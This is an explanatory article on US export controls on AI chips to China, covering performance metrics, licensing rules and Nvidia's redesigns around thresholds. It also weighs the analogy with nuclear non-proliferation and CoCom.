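# US AI Export Policy toward China: From Non-Proliferation to Technology Diffusion

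## AI chips, computing power and US export law

US AI export policy toward China consists of the rules, licences and sales programmes the US government uses to decide who abroad may buy or use American AI chips and models. The current policy dates from October 2022, when the Department of Commerce cut China off from the most powerful AI chips, citing their use in military planning, weapons design and surveillance. Since 2025 the government has also tried to spread American chips and models abroad, reasoning that customers of American firms do not fund the growth of Chinese ones. Both policies are now in force, and they sometimes apply to the same chip.

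An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations AI models require, which are mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones, including the H100 and H200. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. The computing power these chips supply is called compute.

### Why AI models need so many chips

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they run text through the model in fragments called tokens, measure how badly it predicts the next token, and adjust every parameter slightly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. An H100 chip at its peak does just under a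 thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need about two hundred years. Ten thousand chips working at 40 percent of their peak would need less than three weeks. The chips also have to exchange results throughout training, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

Running a trained model takes far less arithmetic than training it, about two operations per parameter for each token of the answer, but it requires a lot of fast memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so serving even one user takes two chips. An H200 holds 141 and can barely fit the model, but it must read every parameter from memory to produce each token. That takes about 29 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes less than 0.5% of that time. Providers therefore use each read to produce tokens for many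 users at once, though a service with millions of users still needs a great many chips.

Older chips can do most of this work, but at a higher cost. Nvidia cites April 2026 benchmarks in which one mid-sized model cost about $0.02 per million tokens to run on the newer B200, against $0.09 on the H100. Nvidia has a commercial interest in figures that favour its newer chip, and the two tests used different software, so the chip alone may not explain the whole gap. Still, buyers who cannot get new chips mostly pay more for hardware and electricity, and are unable to do the work only at the largest scale.

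### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs the H100 in California but has no factory to make it. Its engineers use electronic design automation software, which turns a circuit design into a blueprint that a factory can manufacture. Three firms headquartered in the United States dominate the market for this software: Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, which is owned by Germany's Siemens.

The blueprint then goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC fits 80 billion transistors onto each H100. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal survey published for the American Society of International Law, describes how the factory coats a thin wafer of semiconductor, exposes it to ultraviolet light to transfer a pattern, and etches the pattern into switches.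 The process can involve thousands of such steps and take up to two months, and some of the machines cost more than $100 million each.

A few companies make those machines. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan supplies equipment for coating and etching, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell tools for depositing, etching and inspecting layers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with Micron of the United States as the third supplier. The processor and its memory go into one package, and a server commonly holds eight of these packages.

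A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that few suppliers control and that a buyer cannot easily replace. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written when the 2022 controls came out and published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists four that the United States controls: AI chip designs, design software, manufacturing equipment, and the components of that equipment. The most advanced lithography, the leading foundry and most of the HBM are not on the list because they are not American. Factories in the United States made 12 percent of the world's chips in 2022 and none of the most advanced ones, though TSMC has since begun advanced production in Arizona. Washington therefore controls only part of the chain directly, and for the rest it needs either the help of allied governments or laws that reach foreign companies.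 The 2023 legal survey warned that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could build equipment free of American technology and sell it to China. Both governments later adopted their own controls.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

A rule that restricts "powerful" chips needs a number. The main one in US law is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

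Bit length is the size of the numbers a chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and multiplying speed by bit length cancels out that advantage. Without the multiplication, a manufacturer could change a chip's score by choosing which speed to quote.

The other mistake to avoid is calculating TPP from the sparse speed, which some chips reach by skipping multiplications by zero. Chipmakers often advertise this speed, but TPP uses the dense speed, with nothing skipped. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains that the dense figure is the true performance of the hardware, and that sparse methods tend to make a model somewhat less accurate. Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100 an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, but according to a footnote, the speed without sparsity is half that, or 1,979. The H100's TPP is therefore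 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same result.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

Nvidia made the H20 for China, reducing its speed to fit under American limits. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Its speed is easy to misread because published tables mix dense and sparse figures. *NVIDIA DC Chips Comparison*, for example, lists 4,500 for the B200 under a "sparse" heading, but it also puts the H100's dense 16-bit speed there. The 4,500 is the B200's dense speed. Halving it in the belief that it is sparse would give an incorrect TPP of 18,000, which is below the now important ceiling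 of 21,000.

TPP does not measure memory. The H200's TPP is no higher than the H100's, though it has three quarters more memory and over 40 percent more memory bandwidth (Nvidia 2023). The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it is much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. The US government has since begun to limit memory bandwidth as well.

Under the rules, a data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all its chips, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000.

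### Licences, lists and the reach of US law

The legal basis for US export controls on AI chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keep a list of controlled items and require a licence before any of them leaves the country. The policy can change sharply partly because the Act also lets BIS change the rules without first asking for public comment, so a new rule can bind exporters on the day it appears.

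An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, where each kind of product has an entry with a code. AI chips above certain performance thresholds fall under 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) places computers under 4A090 if any chip inside them meets the main limit in the chip entry, so shipping a chip inside a server does not avoid the rule. Each entry also uses country groups to show where a licence is necessary. The most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Membership follows the State Department's arms-sales rules, so a decision about arms sales can change a country's status under the chip rules. For example, BIS had to remove Cambodia from D:5 after the department took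 it off its own list in November 2025.

When a chip needs an export licence, the chance of getting one depends on the standard officials use to review the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and few companies apply. In 2022 CSIS described the result as a licence requirement in law and a ban in fact. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits and may still refuse it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from the first standard to the second. The chips had to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter had to meet a set of conditions. The H200 falls within these limits, while the B200 exceeds both. BIS expected about 100 more applications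 a year because companies would now think it worth applying. The change covered only shipments from the United States, so an H200 sent to Shanghai from a third country still faced a presumption of denial.

The Entity List is a register of companies, institutes and people. When one of them takes part in a deal as buyer, middleman or final user, the exporter needs a licence for goods that would otherwise move freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, since 2020. A listed company can easily get around the requirement by acting through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates automatically, then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

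The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. Without it, the controls would have little reach, since the H100 is made in Taiwan and can be shipped to customers without entering the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if it comes from equipment that is itself such a product. For example, if a Chinese company uses Synopsys software to design an AI chip above the threshold and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it. No American is a party to the sale, but the software and some of TSMC's machines are American. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of American equipment. The version of the rule for AI chips now covers shipments to any country. The government kept that scope in its latest revision, according to *BIS Issues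 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these rules.

If US export law applies to foreign-made products because they contain American content, manufacturers have a reason to remove that content. A company or trade body that BIS did not name made this point in comments on the 2022 rules and asked for narrower ones. BIS refused, but said elsewhere in the same document that it would consider evidence that firms were redesigning products to avoid American parts.

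### Destination, end user and end use

Export controls can target a place, a person or an activity, and much of the argument over AI chips has been about which to target. The choice matters, for example, when a company in Shanghai wants to use 758 H100s.

A Chinese company that wants restricted AI chips could have them shipped to Shanghai or have its subsidiary in Tokyo buy them. A control on the destination covers the first route, and customs officers need little more than the address to apply it. Japan is not a restricted destination, so only a control on the end user covers the second route, and officials have to know who owns the subsidiary to apply it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that such a control has existed since November 2023. It requires a licence for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they are, and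 BIS repeated this in May 2026.

The third way is to rent chips through remote access. For example, a Norwegian firm with no Chinese owner installs the chips in Norway and rents them to a customer in Shanghai over the network. Neither the destination nor the buyer is grounds for objection, so only a control on end use, meaning what the chips are for, can cover this arrangement. A commenter raised the problem with BIS after the 2022 rules, and in 2023 the bureau replied that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. It acted in November 2026, and an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve a data centre giving companies based in D:5 countries or Macau more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to exceed this limit.

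Each step requires more information. Shipping papers show an address, but the owner may be hidden behind several holding companies, and the use of a chip can change years after the sale. The November rule covers later changes of use, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing them.

Broader export controls are easier to apply but stop more harmless trade. In 2015 the Obama administration tried a narrow control that blocked Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies bought the processors instead, and, as CSIS recounts, the National University of Defense Technology kept building leading supercomputers with them. That failure is much of the argument for the 2022 controls, which restricted the whole country instead of trying to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones.

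### Keeping a capability from a rival and keeping customers

Banning chip sales to an entire country also gives up that market. CSIS described an objection that critics were already raising in 2022. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and could not improve because they had too few customers. Removing Nvidia would give them both customers and revenue. Critics also worried about software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, and customers who switch must re-solve many problems that CUDA has already solved. By one estimate, Nvidia then had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, and barring it from the market gave Chinese firms a common reason to build a substitute for CUDA. CSIS thought the reasoning was sound, but argued that the United States therefore had to cut off design software and manufacturing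 equipment too, so that Chinese designers would have customers but no way to make competitive chips for them.

Officials have put the weight in different places since. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that in advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended H200 sales to China on the ground that, under controlled conditions, they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. By November the bureau was giving both aims in a single sentence. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the wording US government documents have used for artificial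 intelligence since an executive order of 2026.)

US export policy aims to limit China's computing power while keeping Chinese customers buying American chips. These aims conflict because the speed and memory that make an H200 attractive to Chinese buyers are also the reasons for withholding it. Wherever officials set the threshold, China gains computing power from the chips it can still buy, and customers who are refused more powerful ones look for another supplier.

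## How nuclear non-proliferation works, and how much of it fits AI

Governments faced a similar conflict over nuclear technology in the 1950s. Many countries wanted reactors for electricity and research, but the same materials and training could bring them closer to a bomb. Over the following decades, the United States and other suppliers came to sell reactors under conditions while withholding technology for the few steps that lead most directly to weapons. Supporters of tight chip controls cite this system as a model for AI, though it always allowed some nuclear trade.

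### Fissile material, the treaty and the inspectors

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either uranium or plutonium, that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium is common, and more than a dozen countries mine it, but less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Reaching that level takes an enrichment plant with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are expensive and hard to build, so suppliers that withhold them can sell reactors and fuel without providing everything needed to make material for a bomb.

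The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others acquire weapons. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

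The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They check whether a "significant quantity" is missing. This is roughly enough for one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. These inspections worked badly when a government declared only some of its activities, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Since 1997 the agency has therefore offered an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

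The Non-Proliferation Treaty left many export decisions to the supplier countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. France and West Germany were willing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, so if the United States alone had refused to sell, the main effect would have been lost sales for American firms. The Ford administration led the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on common export conditions and on restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences.

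### What Washington asks of a buyer

The United States adds conditions of its own. Before an American company can export a reactor or its fuel, the US and the buyer's government must have a Section 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), lists nine conditions that such an agreement must normally meet. The buyer promises not to use anything it receives for explosives or any other military purpose, and the inspections on those goods never expire. If the buyer tests a bomb or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the US can demand the goods back.

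The most far-reaching conditions are the consent rights, which require the buyer to get American approval before transferring the material to another country, enriching it or reprocessing it. They also cover material the buyer produces itself, such as plutonium from an American-supplied reactor. The foreign direct product rule for chips is similar because it covers goods made abroad with American technology. But BIS can change a chip rule overnight, and the buyer's government has usually made no commitment, whereas a nuclear agreement binds the foreign government that signed it and normally goes through 90 days of congressional review.

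Consent rights can cause friction long after a sale. *US Nuclear Cooperation*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, recounts that around 2012 South Korea wanted to use American-supplied material in its own enrichment and reprocessing programme, while Washington preferred to keep terms dating from 1974. NTI described the talks as increasingly zero-sum. South Korea was by then exporting reactors itself and saw less reason to accept a junior partner's terms.

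### Atoms for Peace and the loss of the reactor market

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The plan was also a Cold War sales campaign, which one adviser hoped would "bind our allies closer to us" and make neutral countries more cooperative. Within a few years the United States had signed cooperation agreements with forty countries, and it supported exports with cheap fuel and government loans. By 1970 American firms had built or begun power reactors in eight countries, including India and Japan.

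In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call Atoms for Peace a discouraging precedent because some of the technology it shared and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument.) India's nuclear test supports their argument. But other countries would have obtained reactors before long even if the United States had refused to sell them. The Soviet Union entered the export market in response to Atoms for Peace and offered help with fewer safeguards.

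American firms' share of reactor exports outside the communist bloc fell from 86 percent in 1970–73 to 39 percent in 1978–80. Congress tightened export conditions after India's nuclear test, and in 1978 it required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Most competing suppliers did not require this. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, could not measure the total effect of the new policies, but it considered them a significant reason for the loss of contracts in Brazil and Iran. The industry was also collapsing at home. Utilities had plans for 125 new plants in 1974 but only two by 1984, as stricter safety standards raised costs and the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power.

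Russia gained most from the American decline. It exported 16 power reactors between 1990 and 2020, while the United States exported six. Its state company Rosatom can offer the reactor, fuel, financing and spent fuel removal in one deal. In Bangladesh, for example, Russia lent 90 percent of the cost of a nuclear plant, to be repaid over 28 years. Russia also has about 38 percent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, according to the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank.

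It is harder to show that lost sales cost Washington influence over non-proliferation. *The US Shouldn't Abandon the Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Ashley Finan of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, who testified to the Senate that a country that stops being a major supplier loses its influence over the norms. *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, likewise warns that a small market share leaves policymakers with fewer tools. Both argue for reviving the American industry, but they have some independent support. When Jimmy Carter left office, his top non-proliferation adviser warned that allies no longer considered the United States a reliable supplier and that its leverage had suffered. Saudi Arabia later resisted promising not to enrich uranium, which gave Russia or China an opening to sell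 with fewer conditions.

The United Arab Emirates is the best counterexample. In 2009 it promised Washington not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the strictest condition in any American agreement, and then bought its reactors from South Korea. The Korean design contained American technology, so Washington had leverage even though South Korea won the main contract. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules also cover Russian sales, and since 1992 they have required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections on all their nuclear material. When a sale went to another supplier, Washington probably lost its own consent rights and a close relationship with the buyer, but the inspections mostly remained.

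Even a dominant supplier can lose a customer. Finland cancelled a Rosatom plant soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* describes the war's overall effect on Russian nuclear influence as mixed.

### CoCom, a system aimed at a rival

The Western allies used a different arrangement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to restrict technology that might strengthen the Soviet military. From 1949 to 1994, CoCom kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products that members would not freely sell to the communist countries. Its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and later Australia. A government that wanted to sell a listed machine tool or computer needed every other member's consent.

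CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors, so it depended on each member's enforcement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that, according to American officials, helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Members also had to keep relaxing the limits on computer exports as ordinary commercial machines exceeded them.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the NPT because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, whereas Western countries used CoCom to restrict exports to the communist bloc. The 2022 chip controls look more like CoCom, since they target China, the main US rival.

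In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the United States could have recruited China to help keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, but that denying it chips ruled this out. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, replies that officials considered and rejected the idea. They thought a large American lead was safer than joint management, and believed that Beijing regards arms control as a trick that helped defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Mallaby had just returned from China, where researchers and company heads seemed more interested in AI safety than McGuire's account implies. McGuire does allow for narrow cooperation, noting that Washington and Moscow quietly worked together on locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

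### Who wants to apply the model to AI

The best-known nuclear-style proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They start from the possibility that AI could automate AI research and give the first country to achieve this a lead that keeps growing. Rivals would regard that prospect as an emergency and might sabotage the leading country's data centres to prevent it. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

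*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in TIME, summarises a proposal that relies on non-proliferation for terrorists, because deterrence does not work well on them. It recommends that governments "treat AI chips more like uranium" by keeping records of where chips go, building limits on authorised uses into the most powerful ones, and giving agencies the power to shut down smuggling routes. The proposal also includes stronger export controls and more American chipmaking, but its main answer to China is deterrence. It therefore gives less support to simply denying China chips than the comparison with uranium might suggest.

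Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any agreement. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to withhold hardware, software, cloud access and technical talent from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Company executives have also argued over the nuclear comparison. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, likened chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang replied that a chip is not enriched uranium and that China could eventually make its own chips, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

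*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes a strategy of leverage, which is the closest match to Atoms for Peace. It lies between control, which keeps advanced AI within a small club of allies, and diffusion, which spreads American technology as quickly as possible. Under leverage, a country gets chips in return for commitments such as protecting model weights from theft or keeping a register of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and later deals in the Gulf both included such conditions. Winter-Levy warns that negotiators can easily misjudge what their chips are worth. If they ask too little, they give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and if they ask too much, the buyer may turn to China.

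### The critics' case

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input because chips are smuggled, Chinese firms can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If freely downloadable models are good enough for most business and military purposes, there is even less to control.

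They still see some value in export controls, which give a government time, but that value depends on how the government uses the time. They would rather govern AI through standards for each field, modeled on those for civil aviation or medicines, than through an "IAEA for AI". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, likewise argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most capable AI.

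### Testing the analogy feature by feature

Calling AI "like" or "unlike" nuclear technology settles little, because some features match and others do not. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI chips and models | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of the input | Few countries can enrich or reprocess | Few firms can make advanced chips or the tools for them | Denial, especially of tools |
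| Number of suppliers | Several governments, including Moscow | Fewer, but China is building its own industry | Denial or conditional supply, while the lead lasts |
| Ease of detection | Material leaves traces and inspectors can weigh it | Large data centres are visible, small ones are not | Conditional supply for large sites, neither for small ones |
| Copying | Nobody can copy plutonium | Anyone holding model weights can copy them | Neither |
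| Obsolescence | Fissile material lasts for millennia | Better chips appear every few years | Conditional supply |
| Civilian use | Power reactors use low-grade fuel | The same chip serves civilian and military users | Conditional supply |
| Threshold | A working bomb | No agreed equivalent | Denial only if a threshold exists |

Chips resemble nuclear material in their scarcity more than the critics acknowledge. Horowitz and Kahn contrast chips with finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore is widespread, and it is the industrial capacity to enrich it that is scarce. Chips are scarce for much the same reason, since so few companies make the advanced equipment needed to manufacture them. An H100 is therefore like enriched fuel, and a chipmaking tool is like a centrifuge. Nuclear suppliers have long guarded enrichment technology more closely than fuel, so the nuclear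 precedent supports restricting tools more than it supports restricting finished chips.

AI chips have few suppliers, which also makes a cartel easier to run than in the nuclear case. But the nuclear cartel included Moscow, the most important alternative seller, while the chip controls exclude China and give it a reason to compete. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. Conditional supply depends on these chokepoints too, because buyers will accept demanding terms only while nobody else offers comparable chips without them.

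Chips compare worst with fissile material on ease of detection. The 758 H100s that exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule fit into 95 servers. At 700 watts each, the chips draw about 530 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of 440 American homes. Nobody will find a site that small from a satellite. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone and is much harder to hide. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) discusses, would require checks on where chips are. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* believes such checks could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. Even then, an inspector would know where a chip was but not what it was computing, and Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

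Neither strategy works for model weights once they are public. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on a portable drive. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a weapon design, which is also information. But someone who steals a bomb design still needs kilograms of fissile material to build the bomb, while someone who copies this model can run it on two H100s. Mallaby adds that a company can cut off a hacker who uses its online service but cannot take back a model the hacker has downloaded. Before release, a developer can guard the weights, and buyers can promise to do the same.

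Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a single failure of control can matter permanently. AI chips become obsolete much sooner. The B200, for example, has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of the H100. A country that wants to keep up has to return to the seller regularly, which gives the seller a chance to renew its conditions. This leverage is weaker than a nuclear fuel supplier's, because a reactor needs fuel and maintenance for 40 years or more, while delivered chips keep working if sales stop. McGuire expects that a halt to exports would take a few years to have its full effect. A cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately, provided it knows who the customer is.

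Denying exports is more costly for AI than for nuclear technology because AI has more civilian uses. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Nuclear suppliers can also sell fuel of a grade that will not explode, but chips have no equivalent grade, because an H100 works equally well for a hospital and a weapons laboratory. Since a TPP limit only distinguishes chips by speed, exporters need conditions of sale to distinguish between users.

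The disagreement over denial is largely about whether AI has a threshold like that of nuclear weapons. A country either has a bomb or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat it. Horowitz and Kahn think AI gains strategic value gradually, though they accept that superintelligence might create a lasting advantage for whoever reaches it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from that possibility. If it is right, even a short delay at the decisive moment could justify losing a great deal in sales.

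McGuire defends the controls without relying on a threshold. He argues that any lead over China is useful, and that a shortage of chips does more harm as models need more of them. Mallaby doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much when companies and armies take longer than that to put a new model to use. McGuire answers that no advantage in deployment could make up for a gap of 18 to 24 months. Without a threshold, the case for the controls depends on how long a lead they can produce and whether the United States uses that time better than China does.

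## From denying China chips to rationing them worldwide, 2022 to 2025

For years the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Under this "sliding scale", the government raised its export limits as American chips improved, so the gap stayed about the same. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan called instead for as large a lead as possible in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Under that approach the limits stay fixed, and the gap grows with each new generation of chips. Sullivan also cited that year's sanctions on Russia as a sign that export controls could weaken an adversary's military over time.

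The first chip rule came three weeks later. BIS revised it several times before Biden left office in January 2025, mostly because chipmakers and buyers had found ways around the previous version.

### How Nvidia designed around the 2022 limits

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that met both of two thresholds. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, though BIS adopted that name later. The second was a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both, with a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

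China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which BIS said made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons programmes. The United States acted alone at first, but BIS promised to replace its controls with multilateral ones if other governments adopted them. It also asked the public whether the limits should be broader.

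Connection speed matters for training, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, which computed as fast as an H100 but had a connection speed of 400 instead of 900. Although the H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

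The limit on connection speed made training in China less convenient but did not prevent it. Slower connections leave chips idle some of the time, though engineers can recover much of that time by reorganising the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and V3 came close to leading American models on many benchmarks.

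### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS removed the connection-speed criterion and required a licence to export to China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 there.

A limit on TPP alone would have had an obvious weakness. A designer could have cut an H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and a buyer could have used four of them in place of one H100. BIS therefore added a second measure:

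performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have the same density, because its TPP and area would both be a quarter as large. Under the 2023 limits, which BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or more. The quarter-size chip would therefore need a licence too.

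A second band covered weaker chips, those with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these chips to China if they notified BIS first and the government did not object.

Nvidia designed the H20 to miss both bands. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Restricted under 2022 limits | Restricted under 2023 limits |
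|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The density limit forced Nvidia to use as much silicon in the H20 as in an H100 to deliver 15 percent of the arithmetic. But the new limits did not cover memory and no longer covered connection speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory and the H100's full connection speed of 900 gigabytes a second. The government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence for export to China.

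The 2022 and 2023 limits followed Sullivan's principle in one respect. BIS kept the limit at 4,800 while American chips improved, so the best chip sold in the United States went from just above it to 7.5 times as high with the B200.

### Third countries

BIS also had to deal with buyers outside China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), officials suspected Chinese institutions of renting restricted chips from foreign cloud companies or using shell companies to build data centres abroad. The October 2023 revision therefore extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located.

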